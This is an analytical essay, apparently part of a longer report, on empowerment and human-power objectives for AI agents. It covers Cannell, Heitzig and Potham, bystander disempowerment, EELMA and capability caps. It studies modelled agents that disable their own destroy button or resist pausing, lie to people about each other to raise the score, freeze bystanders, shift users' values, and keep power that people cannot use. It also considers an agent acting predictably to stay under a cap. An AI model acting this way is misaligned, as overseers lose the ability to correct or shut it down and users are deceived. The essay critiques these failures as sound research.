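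In the simulated kitchen game Overcooked, the method beat both reward inference and Du and colleagues' variance method in all three layouts. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, against 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the variance method. In another layout, the assistant learnt to wait until the human had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The human was a program imitating human play, and Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people.

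They acknowledge problems with this goal. Having a child limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages parenthood for this reason. Anyone could also reverse the sign of the formula and train an assistant to make a political opponent as powerless as possible.

### Cannell's case for empowerment as nearly the whole goal

Jacob Cannell's forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the much bolder claim that maximising human empowerment could largely replace teaching an AI everything people value. Teaching it those values looks extremely hard, and they will change anyway. But if instrumental convergence holds for people too, an AI that maximised their empowerment would supply useful means, such as health, knowledge and wealth, whatever they turned out to want. It would also keep them alive, because people must be alive to influence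 anything.

The argument uses instrumental convergence, usually seen as a danger, as a shortcut to building a benevolent AI. Cannell thinks such an AI would differ from one that seeks power for itself mainly in whose power it calculates. Anyone who objects that an AI could never compute human empowerment well enough must then explain why a selfish AI could compute its own. Cannell concedes that the benevolent AI would also begin by gathering power, in order to help, so people could hardly tell the two apart by watching them. They would need tools for inspecting the AI's workings, or tests in a sealed simulation.

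Tarsney's example of the two positions suggests that the shortcut is less reliable than it looks. The power to rule out one of the four outcomes counts as 0.42 bits of empowerment, and the power to make one more likely counts as 0.21. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give everyone the first power, although people who care about only one outcome do better with the second. More bits are certain to be better for everyone only when they bring nearly absolute power.

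Most of the commenters' objections concern people who want to use their power instead of keeping it. Charlie Steiner wrote that an AI that wants a person to be powerful would oppose the person doing anything with that power, because doing things uses it up. Ideally, the AI would persuade or rewrite the person into wanting power for its own sake. Steiner compared this to rivers running into the sea, because an ordinary human, a sadist and a paperclip maximiser would all end up the same. Another commenter said that people sometimes want to commit to something and lose their other options, as when tourists board a deep-sea submarine or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. The same commenter cited the hovering copilot as proof that this problem can arise in practice.

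Cannell answered that the copilot hovered because it looked only a few moments ahead. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would keep the pilot's options open. On spending, Cannell accepted that such an AI always favours the long term over short-term wishes, such as a good dinner tonight, and proposed that it learn those wishes in the ordinary way. The "almost" in the title refers to this exception. The commenter replied that somebody would then have to decide where the short term ends. The copilot would still hover if the horizon were too short, and the AI would never let anybody spend their savings if it were too long.

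A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if a person decided to stop living after five hundred good years. Cannell thought it would try to prevent this, and that any well-aligned AI would do the same. Someone else pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM argued more generally that people are not in charge of an AI if they have to overpower it or bargain with it to get something they validly want.

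The strongest objection to the formula is that channel capacity measures whether a person's actions make a difference, but not whether the person knows what difference they will make. For example, an AI could sit someone in front of a machine that scrambles every keystroke and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each sequence of keys would lead to a different universe, so the person would have enormous empowerment by this measure, but no idea which keys lead to a good universe. A revised measure could count only results the person can foresee and aim for. Heitzig and Potham's objective starts from goals for a similar reason.

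*Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023), a reply on the same forum, reduces the worry to two cases: an AI that paralyses people to preserve their potential, and one that forbids them to live below it, for example by retiring to the mountains. It proposes that the AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe instead, which seems even further from what people care about. In a comment underneath, someone who is apparently Cannell lists the remaining problems: people are partly altruistic, they discount the future, and nobody has settled how to combine the empowerment of many people into one goal.

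Several of these objections are to maximising empowerment. If the AI only had to keep each person's empowerment above a floor, it would have no reason to stop somebody with plenty of options from giving up some of them to have dinner, have a child or take a submarine trip. A floor doesn't help with the scrambling machine or with the problem of combining different people's empowerment.

### When helping one person costs another

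The problem of combining several people's options arises even if the AI serves only one of them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant with one user and a bystander who shares the space. In its example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has nowhere to meet.

They define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same world:

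D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments discounted. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments the reference is an assistant that moves at random. Unlike reachability measures, this one registers a loss when the bystander can still get somewhere but no longer by their own actions.

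Their theorem concerns "trade-off" actions, each of which raises the user's prospects of empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often, in discounted total, the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If η × δ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up worse off. For example, if η = 4 and δ = 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits from trade-off actions, and if other gains come to at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The theorem is correct but nearly trivial, since the bystander must end up worse off if losses exceed gains. It does show that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do, not just on whether the surroundings make harm possible.

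For the experiments, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, score a point, and get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant can't ask either of them what they want, but it can move boxes. The researchers used 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

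| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk about and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk about, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three ticks | 27% | 96% |

Neither column rises steadily, as both would if more ability simply meant more harm. The rise from the first row to the second is not significant. The fall from 56% to 31% is, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it less often has to choose one that harms the bystander. An assistant with a body can also get in the bystander's way. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

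The power to freeze people had opposite effects on the two assistants. For the assistant helping with an inferred goal, the bystander's movements were probably just interference, and freezing stopped them. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it calculates little gain from freezing anyone. Its low rate may come from this simplification, so it is not evidence that the assistant took the bystander into account.

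Under the definition given, any loss above zero counts, so an assistant that helped and hurt bystanders equally often would score about 50%. Most of the figures are not far from that, but the 96% is well above it. Loss is also measured against an assistant that moves at random, which affects the results. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant left the box in place because moving it did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving the box counts as disempowerment. There would be no loss compared with an assistant that did nothing.

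Yang and colleagues then tried to fix this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which a person had to collect a key before entering a goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher rate than in the earlier layouts, which suggests that scarce, useful objects make the conflict worse. In those 106, the joint goal raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's score rose significantly and the user's fell. Protecting bystanders may therefore leave the person who bought the assistant worse off. With more bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them could take.

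The experiments put three agents and several boxes on a grid of only 25 squares, which is very crowded. On a real street, people can usually walk round an obstacle. The experiments also cover only three steps at a time, and the estimate measures only how a person's first step affects where that person ends up, so it wouldn't capture a loss that builds up slowly. The simulated bystanders never adapt, whereas a real team with nowhere to meet would complain to the manager. The results show that pursuing a well-meant goal can hurt a third party, but the rates can't be carried over to offices or cities.

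### Wants that an assistant can change

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, dispute the assumption made so far in this section that a person's wishes stay fixed while the assistant acts. Researchers often define a safe AI as one that does what people intend, but an AI that talks to people every day also influences what they intend. If the AI's success depends on satisfying people's wishes, it can succeed either by doing what they want or by shifting their wishes towards something easier to provide. It could do the latter without anyone programming it to and without seeking any power for itself. People would still feel that they were making their own choices, while considering fewer and fewer options.

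Their simulations use AI systems that are truthful, don't coerce anyone and only recommend actions. The systems learn by temporal-difference learning, which slightly adjusts the estimated value of an action whenever its result is better or worse than expected. Even so, accidental biases can grow. Suppose two careers are equally good, but the first few people to try one are unlucky. The system then recommends that career less often, so fewer people try it and the low estimate may never be corrected.

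In another simulation, the AI could affect people's values directly, and it changed them drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This could happen if the other influences are random and mostly cancel out. If they push a person one unit in a random direction each day, their typical total after 10,000 days is about 100 units. An AI that pushes a hundredth as hard, but always in the same direction, also reaches 100 units by then. With a hundred times as many pushes of both kinds, the AI's total would be ten times that of the other influences. The result therefore depends on the AI pushing steadily in one direction, which seems more likely if millions of people use the same few models.

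People intend to keep control of their lives, but Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI designed to follow human intent could still take that control away. They say that most safety research treats human judgment as the final check, which fails if the AI has already altered that judgment. They want preserving agency to be a separate goal, with its own penalty, and suggest hard limits on how far an AI may influence people's values. They also think that AIs would increasingly have to judge whether people's agency was safe, because people won't be able to predict the effects of a superhuman system. That looks like a large concession, since the AI would then decide which changes of mind count as losses. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and often leave them freer. The argument makes a good case that following intent isn't enough, but it gives no test for distinguishing this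 kind of influence from the kind that erodes agency.

Neither version of empowerment provides that test. If an assistant gradually talks someone out of every career but one, the person could still take up any of the others, so Klyubin's measure stays the same. Effective empowerment falls, but it would fall in the same way if the person had simply found a vocation.

There may also be a limit to how much control anyone should want. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) describes a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, roughly its capacity to be changed by what it observes. If this also holds for people, an AI that maximised human empowerment would leave people less able to learn from the world.

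### Measuring language-model agents in bits

Researchers can apply the same measure to the agents themselves. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for judging how capable an agent is without writing a test for every task. EELMA uses records of what an agent saw and did. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same numbers. Then, similar to the method of Myers and colleagues, EELMA predicts a later observation twice, once with the agent's action as a clue and once without. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimate of effective empowerment.

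Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games small enough to calculate the true values: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between three rods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80–0.94, where 1 means that both rank the states in the same order. Rewording the observations made a simple count of states unreliable but hardly affected EELMA. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with a way out scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. In these games and in more realistic web and tool-use tasks, agents with more empowerment tended to perform better. Single actions with unusually high scores often marked turning points, so an overseer could use the method to pick out moments that a person should check.

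ank's rules require a single scale for people and AI agents. If a person and an agent used the same website, with the same description of its states, researchers could run both sets of records through EELMA and compare the results in bits. That would be a fair comparison of how much each steered the website during those sessions.

Comparing a person's effective empowerment with an AI agent's would not show which has more power. Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what the agent will do next, so an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation scores zero, even if it could do a thousand other things. The score also changes with the agent's prompt and memory. A developer could bring an agent under a cap on the score by making it predictable, and an agent that understood the cap could behave predictably until acting differently mattered.

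Counting bits also ignores the stakes of a choice. A switch for the hall light and a switch for a city's electricity both count as 1 bit. The measure also counts information per action, while an agent may take thousands of actions in the time a person takes one. Counting bits per hour would correct for speed, but would not determine which subagents to include in the count.

Finally, the estimate can be too low. Each of the two predictions gives a lower bound on the information it captures, and Song and colleagues note that the difference between them can be biased when training is limited. Enforcing a cap requires an upper bound on an agent's power, which this method can't guarantee. It is better suited to tracking successive versions of one agent on a fixed set of tasks, where a sudden rise would be a good reason to look more closely.

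## An objective built from human power

Empowerment measures how much people can affect, whether or not they care about the effects, and nobody has settled how to combine it across many people. The most developed attempt to solve both problems comes from Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an AI agent whose only goal is to keep human power high and spread it fairly. A year later, they revised the theory, including several of its formulas, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

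The agent calculates a score for the future of human power from three inputs: a list of goals that people might have, a model of how a person would behave while pursuing each one, and a world model that predicts the results of actions. It doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham build the score in stages. At each stage they state axioms (conditions that a sensible score should meet) and prove which formulas meet them.

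### One person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for a goal, C, is 1 if the world is already in one of these states. Otherwise,

C now = γ × (expected value of C one step later)

and C is 0 if the world reaches an end state first. With γ just below 1, C is the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced a little for each step of delay. The axiom that does most of the work here is recursion, which makes a person's capability now depend only on what it might be one step later, and with what probability. Several formulas still meet the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say that they simply chose the simplest.

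A person's power then adds up their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

In the three-room example, suppose the person in A might want to be in A, B or C, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. If the door is open, the three capabilities are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the person has 1.30 bits of power. If the door is locked and the agent keeps the key, the third capability is 0 and the person has 0.86 bits.

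The key axiom at this stage is reliability preference, which requires that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes count as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If ζ were 1, they would have equal power, because two goals with a capability of 1 and four goals with a capability of ½ both add up to 2. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none. Two other axioms determine the rest of the formula. Slowing every goal down equally must not change which of two situations offers more power, and a person's total power in two unrelated games must be the sum of their power in each.

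The two light buttons each have the wrong effect 10% of the time, so a person who wants the light on or off gets their wish 90% of the time. If we ignore delay and count only the state of the light after the press, the person's power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

Measuring power over a list of goals can rank two assistants in the opposite order from empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps to act in. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like. The person's empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 bits with the second, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would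 offer the switches. Individual power is 2 bits with the second assistant, while the first leaves every capability at zero. A machine that scrambled a person's keystrokes to decide the fate of the universe would also score low on individual power, because the person could attain a particular goal only by luck.

### Adding up people

The next stage combines everyone's power into one number:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

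where ξ sets how much inequality matters. Take ξ = 1. For two people with 1 and 3 bits, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and P is 0.68. For two people with 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and P is 1. The agent therefore prefers the equal split. A plain sum of the two people's bits would treat the two cases alike, since both come to 4.

The limited trade-off axiom, combined with the more routine ones, is enough to force this shape. It holds that some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. A person's contribution therefore can't grow without limit. In this formula, each person's term shrinks towards zero as they gain power, which limits how much good the agent can do by helping the powerful.

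The formula penalizes inequality in power, measured in bits, rather than inequality in money. In Heitzig and Potham's examples, an agent splits a resource equally if each person's power rises in proportion to their share. But if power rises with the square of the share and there is one unit to divide, the agent gives all of it to one person.

The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice between two things. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, raising k other people from 1 bit to any level can't make up for it, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025, this guarantee holds only when k is 1. If three people have 1 bit each, the agent would take away one person's last choice to raise the other two to 3 bits.

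Protecting one person against eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33, but the agent's objective would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power. To raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1, the agent would let a billion others fall from 10 bits to 2, or from about a thousand options each to four. The revised theory doesn't specify ξ, and it is hard to see a value that protects individuals in a large population without this side effect.

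### Time, chance and soft maximisation

The last stage combines future moments and uncertain futures into a long-term score:

L = −log₂ (expected value of (sum over future moments of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ)

where t is the number of steps until the moment in question, and γᵣ is the agent's own discount factor. The important axiom is again that slowing every goal down equally must not change the ranking. It settles less than before, because it allows three kinds of formula for combining moments, and another three for combining uncertain futures. One kind is neutral about unevenness, one favours it and one is averse to it. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse kind both times.

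With η = 1 and no discounting, a P of 1 now and 3 later scores 0.68, while a steady P of 2 scores 1. With ρ = 1, a coin toss between a future that scores 1 and one that scores 3 has a value of 1.68, so the agent prefers a certain score of 2. Setting ρ to 1 also lets the agent calculate L one step at a time.

The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term score it expects after the action, so it favors higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the best one. If βᵣ is 5, it picks an action whose Q is one bit lower than the best action's about a thirtieth as often as the best one, and an action whose Q is a tenth of a bit lower about 70% as often.

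The abstract for a talk by Heitzig, announced in *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025), gives the reason for this softness. An agent that fully maximised the score would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity only if its world model was right and the formula captured everything that matters about power. Neither is likely, so an agent that maximises the score less strongly may do less damage. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does things it expects to reduce human power.

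### What such an agent would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the agent's behaviour in a series of very small models. In one, the agent decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The chance of picking the right one out of k is e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. The person's power is greatest at k = (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), which is about 19 options when β is 3 and ζ is 2.

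| Options offered | Chance that the person gets what they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

An agent that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Offering nineteen is an improvement, but someone who gets the wrong thing nearly half the time may well feel overwhelmed by that many.

The agent also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants A or B but orders the wrong one 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the agent obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.891. Asking once raises it to 0.964, because an unwanted order goes through only if the person makes the same mistake twice. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay. Under the 2025 formulas, the agent asked twice because those formulas discounted less of the waiting time.

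An agent with this objective will make binding commitments if it can, because people plan better when they know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an agent that can perform task A or task B. If it labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a rational person can attain either goal, so the effective number of goals is 2. If it just does A without asking, the number is 1. If it secretly decides what two unlabelled buttons do, the person has to guess and the number is 0.5, which is worse than having no buttons. The objective therefore gives the agent a reason to be predictable without anyone having to add predictability as a separate goal.

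The objective also has some less welcome results. A person who can attain 100 goals might ask for a pill that causes a permanent coma. With γᵣ at 0.99, the agent would hand it over only if the chance of the person taking it were below about one in a million per step. Like the AI that Cannell defended, the agent would obstruct someone with good reasons for wanting to die.

The agent might also deceive people about each other. In another of the 2025 examples, two people each do best by cooperating if they expect the other not to. If both have accurate beliefs, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the agent convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8, so the agent lies. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people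 believe about each other and what the agent predicts. Needing a separate rule against deceiving people seems a bad sign for a measure of human power.

### The pause button and the destroy button

In another model, the agent can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses the agent until the person presses the button again, and the other destroys the agent. A working button increases the person's power by giving them another choice. But pressing it removes the agent's help, temporarily with the pause button and permanently with the destroy button.

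Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the agent's help and 90 alone. According to the simulation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the agent keeps the pause button working as long as it expects to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. In the 2025 calculation, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a press at each step, the agent left the destroy button working only if the person could attain at least 92 goals alone.

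The revised paper describes the 100 and the 90 as bits, although its proof still treats them as numbers of goals. If they are bits, the limit on pausing under the paper's general formulas falls from one eleventh of the time to about one thousandth, because ten bits of help multiply a person's goals by about a thousand. On either reading, the more useful the agent is, the less pausing it will tolerate.

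Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such a refusal is undesirable, since the agent refuses only when refusing increases human power as the formula measures it. This reasoning is reassuring only if the agent can be trusted to judge its own usefulness, and a person who tries to press the destroy button probably doubts that it can.

### The gridworld test

The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in which a simulated human wanted to reach a particular square on the other side of a locked door that they could not open. The robot didn't know which square, so every open square counted as a possible goal. It first learned how the human would behave for each goal, and then learned by trial and error to raise the human's long-term power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

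This shows that the two-phase learning method can work on a small map without anyone telling the robot the human's goal, but it shows little else. There was only one human, so the experiment didn't test how the formula balances one person's power against another's. The robot had no pause button to disable and nothing to gain at the human's expense. Heitzig and Potham also didn't compare their objective with any other, and a robot that maximised empowerment would probably have opened the door too. Because the human could not use the key, we can't tell from the test whether the robot would choose to hand it over or remain a gatekeeper.

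### When the AI gains more than the people it helps

No term in the score measures the agent's own power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accepts that the agent may end up with more power than the people it helps. For example, the agent might do research for them and make discoveries that only it can understand and use.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with a model in which an agent opens a series of boxes, each full of switches that control different parts of the world. The agent can read all the labels, but people can read fewer than half. Suppose each box holds ten switches and people can read four of them. The agent hands over those four and keeps the other six, because passing on switches that nobody can read would take time and add nothing to human power. After a hundred boxes, people have 400 switches and the agent has 600. The agent doesn't keep the 600 for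 any purpose, but it will flip them if the next box won't open until it does.

Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem, as long as human power rises too. The boxes example partly supports them. If a relative cap barred the agent from ever holding more switches than the person, the agent could not open the first box unless it could discard some of the contents, and the person would be left with nothing instead of 400 switches. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) likewise separates AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks which empirical claims would have to hold for one to lead to the other.

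*Control Inversion*, a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, warns that increasingly capable AI will take power from people instead of giving it to them, according to a summary in Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. On this view, humanity could survive the arrival of such systems but unintentionally lose control of its future.

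If Aguirre is right, Heitzig and Potham's agent should detect the problem, because falling human power lowers its score. The case where people keep gaining power is harder. Like empowerment, the score credits people with everything the agent will help them do, so it rates power that depends on the agent's cooperation as highly as power people hold themselves. The 400 switches are useful to people only while the agent leaves its 600 alone. If somebody steals or retrains the agent, or if its world model is badly wrong, what people can do will depend on how their power compares with the agent's.

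Heitzig and Potham have a partial remedy, though they propose it to stop people from depending too much on the agent. Designers can make the agent assume that it might, with a small probability, break down or turn into an agent that minimises human power. The objective then penalises the agent's own strength. Suppose a strong design gives a person 5 bits of power but would leave them with 0 if it turned hostile, while a weaker design gives 4.8 bits and could only reduce them to 3. With no risk of corruption, the strong design scores higher. With a 1% risk, and the other parameters set to 1, it scores 4.61 and the weaker one scores 4.76.

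This seems a better way to think about relative power than either side's starting point. A power gap between the agent and the people it helps may not harm them while the agent works as intended, but limiting the gap helps protect them in case it doesn't. How strict the limit should be depends on the risk of corruption, which someone has to quantify. An agent that assumes it could be corrupted would presumably also be more willing to keep its destroy button working.

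### Human power as a constraint

An agent doesn't have to maximise human power. It could pursue some other goal, such as helping its current user, and treat human power as a limit on how it does so. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a formula for this, which allows an action only if the expected future after it is at least as good as one in which human power stays at its present level for ever:

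expected discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) after the action ≤ 2^(−ηP now) ÷ (1 − γᵣ)

If P is now 2, with η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.5. An action that raised P to 3 for ten steps and then left it at 1 would come to 2.56, so the agent could not take it.

Like a floor on empowerment, this avoids some of the meddling that comes with maximising. However, sometimes no action may satisfy the constraint. If a coming flood will leave people worse off whatever the agent does, every action breaks the rule, including doing nothing. The same is true if the agent looks after one elderly person whose abilities are declining. Designers could tell the agent to choose the least bad action in such cases, or to compare each action with what would have happened without it. The second option brings back the baseline problems that impact measures have.

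The standard also depends on people's present power, so it drops whenever they lose power for some outside reason, and the agent then has no duty to restore what they lost. A fixed standard, such as human power on the day the agent started, would avoid this but would more often be impossible to meet.

A limit on the combined score also does not guarantee each person a minimum level of power. With ξ = 1, the agent could reduce one person's power from 3 bits to 2 if it raised another's from 1 bit to 1.5. Guaranteeing a minimum would require a separate condition for each person, and with billions of people there would be even more situations in which no action satisfies every condition.

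Someone would also have to check that human power was not declining. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that records of people using a system can help, given a list of goals and labels for when people attain them. The records can be used to compare how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. If people succeed 90% of the time and chance would give 25%, they clearly influence events. A system that always thwarted people would also produce a success rate far from chance, so it matters whether the rate is above or below chance.

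### The world model, the goals and the people

Everything the agent does depends on its model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham suggest a β between 3 and 7 for typical human error rates. An agent that assumed a β of 7 would offer about 1,100 options and expect people to get what they wanted half the time. If the true β were 3, people would succeed about 2% of the time. The agent would still report high human power, because it calculates that power from its model instead of observing it. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce "convenient" models and wishful thinking, and they call for independent teams to try to make the approach fail.

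The list of goals causes similar trouble. The main requirement is that every state of the world belongs to at least one goal, which doesn't determine how finely to divide the states. If the list has a separate goal for each of a hundred kinds of tea, someone locked in a room with all of them has at least 6.6 bits of power. Someone who can choose freely among fifty careers, but can reach no other goal on the list, has 5.6. This is the red and blue bus problem again, except that an agent would now act on the count.

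*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests treating each state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. The result depends on how finely the world model distinguishes states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an agent with this kind of objective could game the choice of goals. They don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

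Finally, someone has to decide who counts as human. The formula raises questions of population ethics as soon as one person is born or dies, whereas the revised paper places them "in very large contexts". Each person adds a positive term to the sum inside P, which lowers the score. Two people with 2 bits each score 1. When a third person with 2 bits joins them, the score falls to 0.42, although nobody has lost any power. If the sum left out the dead, the agent could raise the score by killing people, and with nobody left the score would be infinite.

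Designers would therefore have to keep the dead on the list with a power of zero. They would also have to keep counting after any event that would otherwise end the count early, since each further moment lowers the long-term score in the same way. Unborn people are harder to handle. If people join the list at birth, the agent has a reason to discourage births. If they are listed beforehand with a power of zero, it has a reason to bring about as many births as it can.

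## Whether the limits survive growing capability

AI agents are improving so quickly that a limit may be out of date within a year or two. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. At that rate, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later.

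### What a fixed budget buys

An absolute cap on computing power limits capability less as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, compared their scores with the computation used to train them, and estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. If that rate continued, a training run capped at today's limit could in three years produce a model that would now take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much computation.

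The model would not be 216 times as capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 points a year, while the leading models, whose training budgets were also growing, gained 0.55. They convert the scale into time horizons with the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.3 points makes the time horizon about three times as long. After three years under a fixed training budget, agents could handle tasks about 27 times as long as they can now. By this estimate, freezing the budget removes a little less than half of the yearly gain in points.

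The sixfold figure is rough. Ho and colleagues derived it from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range of plausible values runs from 1 to 50. Over three years, efficiency would not change at the low end of that range and would grow by a factor of 125,000 at the high end. A regulator who cut the limit sixfold every year to compensate would lower it from 10²⁶ operations to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. If efficiency actually grew fiftyfold a year, the reduced limit would still be nearly 600 times too high.

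In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter pointed out that the strongest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

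Very tight caps may loosen more slowly than generous ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varied.

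Falling AI prices could loosen a spending cap, but estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold each year. If that continued for three years, $100 would buy AI work that now costs about $220,000. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of AI of a given quality only roughly halved over a year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while they reason. On Zhu's figures, the cap would loosen slowly or not at all. If an agent can spend its money only on groceries, cheaper AI does not change how much it can buy.

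Limits on copies and running time also become less restrictive as agents grow more capable. Claude Code caps simultaneous subagents at twenty, but in three years twenty subagents will probably be able to do far more.

### When agents overtake people

A relative cap adjusts automatically as people gain or lose abilities, but people's abilities grow slowly. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, largely because of better chips, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

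Suppose that all AI agents together now have a tenth as much freedom as all people together, though nobody has measured this share. Suppose also that the AI total grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, in step with the capacity to run agents, while the human total stays the same. The AI total would then pass the human total in about 18 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years).

| AI total at the start, as a share of the human total | Time to overtake at 4.6× a year | Time to overtake at 2.6× a year |
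|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 months | 9 months |
| One tenth | 18 months | 29 months |
| One hundredth | 36 months | 58 months |
| One thousandth | 54 months | 87 months |

At the faster rate, making the starting share ten times smaller delays the crossing by only 18 months. If the share starts at 10–50%, which is ank's wild guess, the crossing would be 5 to 18 months away. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, which would delay it. Measuring the total by the logarithm of capacity could delay it much more, because the total would then grow far more slowly.

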